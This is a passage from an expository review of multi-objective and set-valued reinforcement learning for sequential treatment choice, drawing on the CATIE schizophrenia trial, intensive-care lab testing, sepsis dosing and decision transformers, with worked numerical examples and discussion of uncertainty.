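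Too many knots would make the method impractical. Lizotte and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 1,290 patients, three decisions and three treatments at each decision. The curve for a first treatment could in theory have had about 15 million knots, but the median was 3,160, and the slowest run took under seven seconds. But each further decision multiplies the theoretical maximum by the number of patients times the number of treatments, which is 3,870 here, so the method suits a trial with a few stages much better than hourly decisions in intensive care.

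### Three outcomes, and drugs that are never best

With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle. At each corner only one outcome counts, and along each edge one of the three has no weight. Plotted as a height above the triangle, each treatment's total at the last decision forms a flat, tilted surface. The surfaces for two treatments meet along a straight line, which divides the triangle into a region for each treatment where its total is higher.

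To average over next states, the program overlays several of these divided triangles. Constrained Delaunay triangulation, a standard geometric procedure, cuts the combined pattern into small triangles within which the average is flat. The program runs a regression at every corner of the small triangles, then finds the best treatment within each triangle. The number of pieces grows at the same rate as the number of knots does with two outcomes. For four or more outcomes, the 2012 paper gives only a general outline, and the worst-case number of pieces grows much faster. Neural networks that take the weights as an input are one alternative, but they don't provide exact boundaries.

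The same calculation can identify treatments that are not best for any patient under any weights. Lizotte and colleagues call these treatments *globally dominated* and suggest using this to decide which drugs a health service should keep available. When a patient's state is a continuous score, a program can't check every possible state, so the test needs a shortcut.

With two outcomes and one score, the problem can be drawn as a map, with the score running across and the weight running up. Each treatment that is ever best has a region on this map. Every region must touch either the edge of the map or a point where three treatments tie. Otherwise, one other treatment would surround it, which is impossible because the boundary between two treatments is a hyperbola, whose branches continue until they leave the map. Checking the edges and the three-way ties therefore finds every treatment that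 is ever best. For ten treatments, checking all 120 trios took about 0.06 seconds. With more scores or outcomes, the proof depends on a conjecture that Lizotte and colleagues believe but have not proved.

A drug that fails this test may still be a reasonable compromise, like "a little of both" in the hypotension example. A fifth drug that scored 0.6 for symptom relief and 0.45 for avoiding weight gain would never have the highest total. But at w = 0.43 its total would be only 0.007 below the best, and a health service would gain almost nothing by removing it.

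### The schizophrenia trial

The data came from the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health. The trial ran from 2001 to 2004 and enrolled 1,493 patients at 57 American sites. It compared several newer antipsychotic drugs with perphenazine, which *What CATIE Found* (Swartz, Stroup and colleagues, 2008) describes as a proxy for the older generation. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reported the first phase.

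In phase 1, patients took a randomly assigned drug (olanzapine, perphenazine, quetiapine, risperidone or ziprasidone) for up to 18 months, and neither they nor their doctors knew which one. The share who stopped their first drug early was 74% overall and ranged from 64% on olanzapine to 82% on quetiapine. Most patients therefore faced a second treatment decision, so the trial is well suited to testing a method that plans sequences of treatments.

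The options in phase 2 depended on why the patient had stopped:

- If the first drug had not controlled the symptoms, the patient had a one-half chance of receiving clozapine. Otherwise the patient received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine, with equal chances. Clozapine often works when other drugs have failed, but its severe side effects limit its use.
- If the side effects had been unacceptable, the patient received olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone, again with equal chances.

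In phase 3, clinicians helped patients choose a drug openly, based on their experience in the first two phases, according to *Imputed expression of schizophrenia‐associated genes and cognitive measures in patients with schizophrenia*.

Random assignment gives this trial a large advantage over the hospital records used in most of the studies described so far. Doctors could not steer the sickest patients towards one drug, so the hidden link between severity and treatment that Rhee suspected in the stroke registry is much less of a concern.

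Lizotte and colleagues simplified the design. They describe patients as equally likely to receive each of the five drugs in phase 1, but ziprasidone joined the trial only after about 40% of the patients had enrolled. The 231 patients with tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause, could not receive perphenazine. Lieberman and colleagues restricted their comparisons of these two drugs to patients who could have received them. *Persistent cannabis use as an independent risk factor for violent behaviors* also describes an intermediate step, in which patients who did not respond to perphenazine received one of three newer drugs at random before they became eligible for phase 2.

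### What the trial data favoured

Lizotte and colleagues scored each patient on three outcomes at the end of their time in the study. They measured symptoms with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which runs from 30 to 210, with higher scores for worse symptoms. They used body mass index (BMI) for weight gain and the Heinrichs-Carpenter scale for quality of life, including relationships, work and daily activities. They converted each measurement to a percentile of the patients' scores at the start of the trial, and reversed the percentiles for symptoms and BMI so that higher was always better. A patient who finished at the 30th percentile for symptoms and the 60th for BMI therefore scored 70 and 40. With weights of 0.75 on symptoms and 0.25 on BMI, the total is 62.5.

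The patient state was the symptom percentile at the start of each phase. The regressions also adjusted for tardive dyskinesia, recent hospital stays and the type of clinic. Only a few patients entered phase 2 because of persistent symptoms, so Lizotte and colleagues combined the three alternatives to clozapine into one option. The table gives results only for symptoms and BMI.

| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only BMI counts | Never best |
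|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after the first failed on symptoms | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (combined) | None |
| Second drug, after intolerable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

If the first drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine was the best choice except for patients who cared strongly about controlling their BMI. If the first drug had caused intolerable side effects, the best choice for a patient with average symptoms changed from olanzapine to risperidone and then to ziprasidone as the weight on BMI increased.

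These results broadly fit earlier findings. Lieberman and colleagues found that patients stayed on olanzapine longest but were also more likely to stop it because of weight gain or metabolic effects. The agreement is reassuring, but it also means that the new method mainly showed where the trade-offs lie.

Adding quality of life changed the best treatment less than one might expect. For a patient with average symptoms choosing a first drug, ziprasidone was best when BMI had a large weight, and olanzapine was best otherwise. Ziprasidone was best over a wider range of BMI weights as weight moved from symptoms to quality of life. After a first drug had failed on symptoms, clozapine was best if only symptoms or only quality of life counted, and the combined alternative was best only with a relatively large weight on BMI. After intolerable side effects, the order was again olanzapine, risperidone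 and ziprasidone. Once a patient had chosen the weight on BMI, dividing the rest differently between symptoms and quality of life usually did not change the best second drug. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that this is because controlling symptoms also improves quality of life. If so, a doctor could often skip the difficult question of which of the two matters more.

However, the list of first drugs that are never best did change. With three outcomes, perphenazine, quetiapine and risperidone were still never best for a patient with average symptoms, but no first drug was ruled out for every patient. The two-outcome weights are only one edge of the triangle, so adding an outcome can bring a drug back into consideration but cannot rule out a drug that was best somewhere on that edge. Perphenazine might look better still if the reward included cost, since Lieberman and colleagues found it about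 as effective as three newer drugs and noted that the spread of newer drugs had increased spending. It might look worse if the reward included movement disorders, which more often led patients to stop taking it.

The result that clozapine is best for most weights also needs caution, because the reward penalises side effects only if they show up in BMI or quality of life. Doctors usually hold clozapine back because of its severe side effects, so the comparison left out much of the reason to avoid it. A patient reading the result could easily miss this.

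### How to read a switching point

A weight of 0.6 on BMI means little to most patients. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a conference poster by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, proposes expressing such weights as exchange rates. If the second outcome has weight w, one point on it is worth w / (1 − w) points on the first, so a weight of 0.75 on BMI makes one point of BMI worth three points of symptom relief. In the poster's example, a patient who would give up seven points of symptom relief for one point of better functioning has a weight of 0.875 on functioning.

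Exchange rates depend on the units, and the CATIE analysis uses percentiles, which patients don't normally think in. Placing a respondent from Doane and colleagues' survey on the display would require converting both the pounds gained and the improvement in symptoms into percentiles.

A poor choice of units can also make the display misleading. Lizotte and colleagues repeated one analysis with the BMI score multiplied by 50. The same three drugs remained best in the same order, but two of them were best only in a narrow range of weights near zero. A switching point at 0.5 would move to about 0.02. Someone who tried only the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on could then miss a drug, but the exact method would still find it.

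### How certain are the switching points?

The display shows each switching point as a sharp line, with no margin of error. Lizotte and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis provides no measure of uncertainty, and they say only that a treatment that fails their test is *estimated* to be dominated. This gap is serious because a small error in a drug's estimated benefit can move a switching point a long way.

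Suppose one drug is 6 points better than another on symptoms and 4 points worse on BMI. The switching point is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. If the true advantage on symptoms is 2 points, the switching point is 0.33, and if it is 10 points, 0.71. So if the estimated advantage could be off by up to 4 percentile points in either direction, it is uncertain which drug is better over more than a third of the range of weights.

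When the switching point is hard to locate because two drugs have similar totals, a patient loses little by choosing the wrong one. In this example, a patient with w = 0.5 would choose the first drug, which appears to be better by 1 point. If its true advantage on symptoms is 2 points, it is actually worse by 1 point, so the patient loses only that 1 point. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that a patient near a switching point could decide on other grounds, such as the dosing schedule or the price. They also propose recommending several treatments when the evidence can't separate them, or when the difference is too small to matter in practice. Recommending several treatments would make the policy set-valued, but the 2012 analysis doesn't do this.

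One way to estimate the uncertainty is to draw new samples of patients from the trial data, repeat the calculation on each, and see how much the switching points move. With fitted Q-iteration, however, this procedure must be specially adapted to give valid confidence intervals, and the adapted versions are slow even with a single reward.

Missing data add a further error that resampling alone would not reveal. Lizotte and Murphy worked on an earlier, single-reward analysis of CATIE that corrected for missing data, but the 2012 analysis does not. Of the three outcomes, quality of life is probably the most affected. *Prediction of quality of life in schizophrenia using machine learning models* reports very high attrition in the trial, and only 952 of 1,460 patients completed at least two of the four visits it used. Final measurements also came at different times. A patient who left after three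 months had less time to gain weight than one who stayed for 18, so a drug that patients quickly stopped taking could look better on BMI than it was.

Lizotte and colleagues call their method a first step towards decision support, and they did not test the display with patients or doctors. The display is still a better way to present a learned policy than a single recommendation, because a patient can see how much her own priorities matter. When one drug is best across nearly the whole scale, a long discussion of her weights would waste her time.

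### Weights that stay the same

The exact calculation relies on a weighted sum, so it can't express a firm limit on weight gain. Lizotte and colleagues considered other ways of combining outcomes but expected them to be much harder to compute and to interpret for a sequence of treatments.

The method also assumes that a patient's weights stay the same throughout treatment. Suppose a woman starts treatment on olanzapine with a weight of 0.1 on BMI. She stops the drug after it makes her gain 20 pounds, and now puts a weight of 0.6 on BMI. The display for the second decision already covers 0.6, so she can still find the best second drug for her new priorities. But the calculation for her first drug assumed that she would choose the second one with a weight of 0.1. Given that her priorities would change, ziprasidone might have been the better first drug. Lizotte and Laber later developed a method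 that does not require the weights to stay fixed.

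## What if a patient's preferences change partway through treatment?

The woman who started on olanzapine chose her first drug as if she would give symptom relief and avoiding weight gain the same weights when choosing her second. An invented example shows how that assumption can leave a patient worse off. A patient starts with a strong drug or a mild one and chooses again a few months later. Each sequence of drugs has one score from 0 to 10 for symptom relief and another for avoiding weight gain, and w is the weight on avoiding weight gain.

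| Sequence | Symptom relief | Avoiding weight gain | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug, then stay on it | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Strong drug, then switch to a mild one | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Mild drug, then switch to a strong one | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Mild drug, then stay on it | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

At w = 0.1, the best plan is to start the strong drug and stay on it. Suppose the patient starts it, but by the second decision w has risen to 0.6, as it would have on either drug. She now switches to the mild drug and ends up with a total of 4.8, whereas starting with the mild drug would have led to 6.4.

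Starting with the strong drug was also the wrong choice by her old weights. Because she would make the second choice at w = 0.6, starting with the strong drug led to a result worth 3.3 at the old weights, while starting with the mild drug would have led to one worth 4.4. The strong drug's value of 8.2 in the plan depended on her staying on it.

She could try to forecast the change. If she judges each sequence by the weights she will hold at the end, starting with the mild drug is better when the chance of the change exceeds about 52%. But patients' priorities change in different directions during an illness, so a forecast for one person would be little more than a guess.

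### Keeping every treatment that some preference could favour

Lizotte and Laber's method allows for changing preferences without forecasting them. It produces a set-valued policy, which lists several acceptable treatments for each patient state and leaves the choice to the patient and clinician. At the next decision, the patient chooses from a new list based on her priorities at that time.

Which treatments stay on the list depends on how they are compared. Lizotte and Laber give an example with four treatments at the last decision, scored on two outcomes: (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). Weighted sums keep only the two extreme treatments. At equal weights each of these totals 5, while (4.9, 4.9) totals 4.9, and at any other weights one of the extremes scores even higher. Pareto comparison also keeps (4.9, 4.9), because no other treatment beats it on both outcomes. It removes (4.6,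 4.6), although a clinician might want to keep that treatment, for example because it is cheaper or because the patient is allergic to the slightly better drug.

Every Pareto-optimal treatment is best under some way of combining the outcomes, though not always under a weighted sum. For instance, a patient who refuses anything below 4 on either outcome would choose the treatment that scores 4.9 on both. The Pareto list is therefore useful to patients with firm limits as well as patients whose weights change.

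Milani Fard and Pineau had earlier used set-valued policies with a single reward. These policies could guarantee a nearly optimal total reward even if the user always picked the worst treatment in the set. That guarantee doesn't carry over to several outcomes with unknown weights, because there is no single total reward.

### One calculation for every possible future

At the last decision, the algorithm only has to predict each outcome and compare the treatments. An earlier decision is harder because a first drug has no single predicted result. The strong drug in the table leads to (9, 1) or (3, 6), depending on what the patient does next. Lizotte and Laber therefore value each first drug separately for every policy that might govern the later choice:

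1. For the last decision, fit a regression for each outcome and list the Pareto-optimal treatments for every patient in the data.
2. Find the policies that always choose from these lists.
3. For each such policy, predict the patients' later outcomes and use the predictions as targets in new regressions for the earlier decision.
4. Collect the results as a set of Q-functions, one for each future policy. Each of them predicts every outcome for a given patient and first treatment.
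5. Compare the first treatments across the whole set and list those worth keeping.

With more than two decisions, the algorithm repeats the process and combines each new policy with each Q-function already in the set.

The second step would be computationally infeasible without a further restriction. If 100 patients each have two acceptable second drugs, there are 2^100 ways to assign them, or about 10^30. Most of these assignments make no clinical sense, such as those that give one drug at symptom scores of 40 and 42 and the other at 41. Lizotte and Laber consider only policies that the regression features can represent. Such a policy scores each treatment with a linear function of the features and picks the treatment with the highest score. With two drugs and symptoms as the only feature, the policy gives one drug above a cut-off symptom score and the other below it. For 100 patients with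 different symptom scores, this allows only 200 assignments.

For n patients, k treatments and d features, the number of representable policies is at most of the order of

n^d × k^(2d)

This limit is polynomial in the number of patients, so doubling n multiplies it by 2^d but squares the 2^n unrestricted assignments. In the CATIE schizophrenia trial, the restriction made the calculation feasible. It reduced the number of second-phase policies from more than 10^124 to 1,213 for patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, and from 1,048,576 to 98 for those whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms. Standard optimisation software listed the remaining policies in under a minute.

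Lizotte and Laber defend the restriction by pointing out that fitted Q-iteration with the same features would never learn any other policy, whatever single reward it used. But patients' choices don't have to follow a rule based on those features. A woman who picks her second drug because the first one ruined her sleep is not following a rule based on symptoms and BMI, so the calculation may not include the sequence of treatments she would choose.

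### Good under some future, or under every future

Lizotte and Laber offer a lenient rule and a strict rule for choosing which first treatments to list. The lenient rule keeps a treatment if, under at least one future policy, no other treatment, whatever policy follows it, can beat its result on every outcome. The strict rule keeps a treatment only if this is true under every future policy.

In the example, the lenient rule keeps both first drugs. The strict rule removes the strong drug because switching away from it gives (3, 6), which is worse on both outcomes than the (4, 8) from staying on the mild drug. This protects the patient from the mistake described above. But if her weight stays at 0.1, losing the strong drug lowers her score by 1.7 points, from 8.2 to 6.5.

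The strict rule guarantees only that, if the patient keeps choosing from the lists, no alternative would have had a better predicted result on every outcome. She may still dislike the result. For example, starting with the mild drug and switching to a strong one satisfies the rule but has the lowest total in the table at w = 0.6. The strict rule can also leave the list empty when every treatment has some future in which another beats it, so the full algorithm uses the lenient rule.

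### Differences too small to matter

Pareto comparison does not account for the size of a difference. It removes (4.6, 4.6) even though it is only slightly worse than (4.9, 4.9), and it keeps a treatment that is slightly better on one outcome and far worse on the other. Lizotte and Laber instead propose *practical domination*, which uses a threshold Δ for each outcome. Clinicians set each Δ so that smaller differences do not matter in practice. Treatment X practically dominates treatment Y if Y is not better by more than Δ on any outcome and is worse by more than Δ on at least one.

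This is close to how a doctor would reason, but it is not transitive. Suppose Δ = 0.5 and there are three treatments, X (4.9, 4.9), Y (3, 5.2) and Z (1.8, 5.6). X dominates Y because Y is only 0.3 better on the second outcome and is 1.9 worse on the first. Y dominates Z because Z is only 0.4 better on the second outcome and is 1.2 worse on the first. But X does not dominate Z, because Z is 0.7 better on the second outcome. If only X and Z exist, the patient can choose between them. If Y also becomes available, she is left with only X, because Y dominates Z and X dominates Y.

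With three outcomes, the list can even end up empty. Suppose the treatments score (5, 5, 5), (5.8, 4.6, 4.6) and (5.4, 5.4, 4.2), again with Δ = 0.5. The second dominates the first, the third dominates the second, and the first dominates the third.

*Strong practical domination* fixes this with a stricter condition: X removes Y only if Y is no better than X on any outcome and worse by more than Δ on at least one. The relation is transitive, and with Δ = 0.5 it keeps all four treatments in the earlier example. However, it also keeps Y in the example above, even though Y is 1.9 worse than X on one outcome and only 0.3 better on the other. Lizotte and Laber suggest leaving such treatments on the list with a warning.

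### How many first drugs remain?

Lizotte and Laber compared these rules on data from 1,460 CATIE patients, again using percentile scores for symptoms and BMI as outcomes. The table shows how many of the five first-phase drugs each rule kept, averaged over the patients' starting states. The practical rules used a threshold of 2.5 percentile points.

| Rule | Average number of drugs kept | Patient states that lost at least one drug |
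|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums with fixed weights (the earlier method) | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto comparison, lenient | 4.14 | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, lenient, without drugs that drew a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| Strong practical domination, strict | 2.56 | 100% |

For many patients, the earlier method left only olanzapine and ziprasidone. Together they eliminated the more moderate drugs, just as (9, 1) and (1, 9) eliminated (4.9, 4.9).

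The increase from 2.26 to 4.14 drugs does not show how much changing preferences matter, because Pareto comparison allows both for changing preferences and for preferences that no weighted sum can express. The strict rule also allows for both, yet its lists were hardly longer than those of the earlier method.

Lizotte and Laber argue that when two rules are both acceptable, the one that offers more choice is preferable. By that standard, a longer list of drugs is better, and a rule that never removed a drug would get a perfect 5. The rule that averaged 4.30 drugs removed none of the five in 45% of patient states. The analysis also has no measure of statistical uncertainty, and Lizotte and Laber name adding one as a next step.

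### Asking for thresholds instead of weights

Lizotte and Laber built on a simpler version of the method, for two treatments and at most two decisions, which Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) described in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*. To avoid asking anyone for an exchange rate between outcomes, they ask for the smallest difference on each outcome that would justify changing a patient's treatment if everything else stayed equal. A clinician can answer this for symptoms without thinking about weight gain. The policy recommends one treatment alone if it is better by at least that difference on one outcome and not worse by as much on the other. Otherwise it offers both.

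In a simulation, Laber and colleagues compared these sets with policies trained on a fixed weighted sum. They varied the share of patients for whom the two outcomes favoured different treatments. When that share was 10%, the fixed policies did well unless their weights were badly wrong. When it was 45% or 80%, a fixed policy with slightly wrong weights could have almost as much regret as a clinician who always picked the worse treatment from the set. A clinician who picked the better treatment 75% of the time had fairly stable regret whatever the patient's weights were.

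Much of the advantage depends on the assumed figure of 75%. A more robust finding is that with 10% conflict, when 80% of patients had a single best treatment, always picking the worst treatment from the sets still beat choosing correctly 75% of the time among all treatments. This benefit disappeared as fewer patients had a single best treatment, so the sets can help even a poor decision-maker, but only when they remove many bad options.

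Laber and colleagues used a chronic depression trial of 336 patients to compare the drug nefazodone alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy, with depression and physical functioning as the outcomes. Their policy recommended the drug alone for only five patients. For the others, it recommended either the combination or a set containing both treatments, which left the choice open. The therapy required up to two clinic visits a week, a burden that neither outcome measured. Patients given the choice could take that burden into account.

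The CATIE results were less helpful. For the 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, Laber and colleagues compared olanzapine with the three alternatives combined. They estimated by regression that, for a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 percentile points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on BMI. Both differences exceeded the 5-point threshold, so the policy offered both options to everyone.

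Even that result is fragile, because the standard error of the symptom advantage was about 3.4 points and the true advantage could easily be below 5. If it was, the policy should have recommended only the alternatives. A set based on thresholds can therefore look cautious even when its contents depend on whether a noisy estimate falls above or below a threshold.

Laber and colleagues compared perphenazine with the four newer drugs for the first phase. Their algorithm found 61,659 policies that patients might follow in the second phase. For the one patient they show in detail, only the newer drugs were favoured under some of these policies, while both options remained open under others, so the method offered both options.

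### When there are dozens of decisions

Each step back to an earlier decision can multiply the number of Q-functions by the number of representable policies. With 1,000 such policies at each step, 18 decisions over three days of sepsis care could require 10^51 Q-functions. Each added feature also raises the upper bound on the number of representable policies, by a factor of 400 for 100 patients and two treatments. Intensive care researchers have therefore kept the idea of removing inferior treatments but dropped the separate calculation for every future policy.

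Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, used data from 6,060 intensive-care admissions to learn when to order four blood tests. Testing too often is costly and uncomfortable, and repeated blood draws can contribute to anaemia. A test increased the reward if organ failure had just worsened, if a treatment followed in the next hour, or if the result was likely to differ from the last one. Each test also carried a penalty, which was larger if the previous one was recent.

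At each round of fitted Q-iteration, Cheng and colleagues removed an option only if the other was better on all four parts of the reward. For a yes-or-no decision, this usually leaves both "test" and "don't test", which is not a recommendation. They therefore reduced the set to a single answer by ordering the test only if it looked better on every part, with some tolerance on cost. They adjusted this tolerance until the policy ordered about as many tests as clinicians had. Past practice therefore determined the trade-off between cost and information, and the final policy gave patients and clinicians no choice between options.

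Cheng and colleagues report that their method can reduce testing and often suggests tests well before patients need a ventilator or dialysis. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on the evaluation because policies that ordered tests at random often scored higher than the clinicians. One such policy had only a 1% chance of ordering a test at each step, yet it was estimated to gain more information than clinicians, who tested more often. This is a serious problem for the estimates. Riachi and colleagues also argue that the organ-failure part of the reward wrongly penalises frequent testing of very ill patients. That objection seems mistaken, because Cheng and colleagues' formula gives credit for a test when the organ-failure score has just risen by two points or more.

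*Pruning* removes poor treatments before the main learning begins. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, applied it to 20,912 intensive-care stays with sepsis and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The goal was survival for 90 days. Changes in organ failure and lactate served as more frequent but less reliable signals. The method has three steps:

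1. Train one neural network to predict the long-term total of each reward separately. Each update draws a random list of weights to decide which treatment comes next.
2. In each patient state, draw many more lists of weights and pick a treatment for each, usually one with a high total. Remove the treatments that never come up.
3. Learn a policy from the survival reward alone, choosing only among the remaining treatments.

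A single network can replace the huge set of Q-functions, but it only approximates them. Its predicted total reward is linear in the weights, whereas the true best total changes slope wherever the best next treatment changes.

The weights here represent doubt about how far to trust lactate and organ-failure scores as signs of survival, whereas Lizotte and Laber's method deals with uncertainty about what a patient will want. In a sepsis simulator, pruning made learning less sensitive to a poor choice of weights. When Shirali and colleagues raised the weight on the intermediate signals from 0.1 to 1, the return of ordinary Q-learning fell from 2 to −8, while performance with pruning remained stable.

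On the hospital records, stricter pruning left fewer treatments but excluded more of what doctors had done:

| Pruning | Treatments left out of 25 | Doctor's actual choice still available |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% |

Four treatments chosen at random would include the doctor's choice about 16% of the time, so the pruning did reflect clinical practice to some extent. But half the time, a doctor working from the strict list would not find the dose she would have given. The policy learned after strict pruning had the highest estimated value, 66, against 51.9 for clinicians and 35 for the best version of conservative Q-learning without pruning. The standard errors were about 20 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The estimates also relied on weighted importance sampling, which tends to favour policies close to past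 practice.

### How long should the list be?

When a set-valued policy lists all five drugs as acceptable, the drugs may suit different preferences, or the data may be too weak to separate them. Lizotte and Laber's lists don't distinguish these cases. The doctor should ask the patient what matters to her in the first case, but her answer would not help much in the second.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses the statistical part of the problem for a single decision and a single outcome. One of its methods puts a confidence interval around each treatment's expected result and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. If the intervals are 60–80%, 55–75% and 30–50%, the highest lower limit is 60%, so the method keeps the first two treatments and drops the third. If the intervals are valid, the list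 of kept treatments contains at least one of the best treatments with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It may also contain poor treatments, and a list of every treatment would trivially satisfy the guarantee.

They also point out that a list has no value until someone chooses from it. Suppose two treatments on a list succeed in 70% and 64% of patients. If clinicians choose at random, the expected success rate is 67%. If they prefer the better one three to one, as past records might suggest, it is 68.5%. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use assumptions like these because historical data do not show how clinicians would choose from a new list. Laber and colleagues' figure of 75% served the same purpose. A trial in which patients and clinicians used the lists would be more informative than either assumption.

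A combined method would need confidence intervals for several outcomes under every possible future policy. The lists of treatments would probably become even longer, because a treatment could stay on a list either for its merits or because there is too little evidence to rule it out.

A short table of consequences would often help a patient more than a list of acceptable treatments. The patient in the opening example knows her current weights and is unsure only about her later ones. From a list, she would learn only that both first drugs are acceptable, so it would be more useful to show her that the strong drug is worth 8.2 if her priorities hold and 4.8 if they shift to w = 0.6, while the mild one is worth about 6.5 either way. Lizotte and Laber suggest showing the predicted outcomes alongside the list, and their algorithm already computes them.

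## Can one policy take the weights as an input?

Lizotte and Laber's exact calculation could require 10^51 Q-functions for three days of sepsis care. A *preference-conditioned policy* avoids this by using an approximation. It is a single neural network that takes the patient's state and the outcome weights as inputs and returns a treatment, so it doesn't need retraining when the weights change. A doctor who enters a weight of 0.7 on blood flow and 0.3 on freedom from fluid overload might get a recommendation for fluids, and a doctor who enters the reverse for the same patient might get a vasopressor.

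### One network, many weightings

The network learns by training on many weightings. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for programs that learn by trial and error. The program draws a random list of weights at the start of each episode and acts under them, and training makes the actions with better weighted results more likely.

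The same hour of a hospital record can serve as a training example for any weighting, because the weights matter only when the program adds up the outcomes. Suppose that in the hour after a fluid bolus, a patient's blood flow improved by 2 and her fluid overload worsened by 1. With weights of 0.7 on blood flow and 0.3 on fluid overload, that hour earns 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. With the weights reversed, it earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The program can train on either score, even if nobody on the ward ever had those priorities. But the records lack the results of treatments that only those priorities would have led to.

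Training programs often rescale rewards to keep learning stable, and this can change the weights without anyone noticing. In an engineering paper, *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) show that rescaling each outcome separately distorts the stated preference, while rescaling the weighted total preserves it. Say a patient wants equal weights, and treatments typically differ by 10 points on survival and 1 point on comfort. If the program divides each outcome by its typical difference, a point of survival counts a tenth as much as a point of comfort, so the weights in the original units become 0.09 for survival and 0.91 for comfort. The distortion also depends on the current policy, so it can change during training.

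A policy that takes the weights as an input also needs a way to obtain them. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), a statistical method for choosing among several treatments at each stage, estimates the weights from a patient's answers to multiple-choice questions and allows them to change between stages. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, instead models patient and provider preferences that may conflict.

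A conditioned policy can respond as soon as the weights change. Halfway through a game of Tetris, de las Heras Molins and colleagues shifted the weights from dropping pieces quickly and making combinations to rotating pieces, and the program soon rotated pieces much more often. However, a conditioned policy does not plan for such a change, so the patient whose weight on avoiding weight gain later rises from 0.1 to 0.6 would still start on the strong drug.

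### Q-learning with a weight input

Conservative Q-learning needs only a few changes to accept weights:

1. Keep the reward for each outcome separate in the records.
2. For each recorded step, draw a list of weights and feed it to the network along with the patient's state.
3. Compute the target: the weighted reward, plus γ times the highest Q in the next state under the same weights.
4. Adjust the network towards the target, with a penalty for high values on treatments that the doctor did not give.
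5. Repeat over many steps and weightings. The finished policy picks the treatment with the highest Q for the patient's state and weights.

The penalty in the fourth step is

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a is the treatment the doctor gave, the sum runs over all treatments a′, and α sets the strength. Suppose the network values three treatments at 4, 5 and 8. If the doctor gave the one valued at 8, the bracket equals 0.07. If the doctor gave the one valued at 5, it equals 3.07, and training pushes the 8 down and the 5 up. In Shirali and colleagues' sepsis data, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the agreement between ordinary conservative Q-learning and doctors' choices from 10.4% to 26.2%.

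This penalty does not depend on the weights, so it works against their purpose. On a ward that mostly gave fluids, it pulls the policy towards fluids for every patient, including those who most want to avoid overload. A penalty strong enough to prevent inflated estimates may leave the weights with little influence on the policy.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, but because the network takes the weights as an input, its value estimates can vary nonlinearly with them, as the highest achievable total reward does. The method also needs enough past patients who received each treatment that some weighting favours. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* adds that conservative Q-learning constrains only the choice of treatment, not the patient states that follow. A series of doses that are each common in the records could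 therefore still lead to a state that hardly any past patient was in.

### Asking for a result

A *decision transformer* does without Q-values. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict which treatment comes next in a course that ends with a given result. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (2025) describes this as turning offline reinforcement learning into sequence modelling. The method has four steps:

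1. At each point in a patient's record, add up the rewards from there to the end. This total is the *return-to-go*.
2. Write the record as a sequence of return-to-go, state and treatment, repeated for every step.
3. Train the network to predict each recorded treatment from everything before it in the sequence.
4. For a new patient, enter the current state and a high but realistic return-to-go. The network returns the treatment that tended to accompany such a result.

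*ClinSDT* (2026), a decision transformer for sepsis, rewards each fall in SAPS-II, a severity score used in intensive care. If a patient's score drops from 50 to 42 at the next step and then stays there, the return-to-go at the start is 8.

With several outcomes, the sequence can include a return-to-go for each outcome as well as the weights. Training then doesn't require a weighted sum. In the hypotension example, a doctor could ask for 6 on blood flow and 5 on freedom from overload, the compromise that no weights would select. But the records must contain whole courses of treatment that came close to the requested result. If the doctor asks for 10 and 9, which no policy in the example achieves, the network's treatment choices would only be guesses.

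The method can also recommend a worse treatment because a few patients were lucky on it. Suppose a risky drug gives one patient in ten a total of 10 and the rest 0, for an average of 1, while a reliable drug always gives 6. If the doctor asks for 10, the network recommends the risky drug, because only patients on that drug reached 10.

Combining the best parts of different treatment courses is harder for a transformer than for Q-learning. Suppose one patient had a good early treatment and a poor late one, a second patient had the reverse, and both did moderately well. Q-learning estimates the value of the good early treatment as if the good late one would follow, whereas the transformer's training data shows the good early treatment only with a moderate result.

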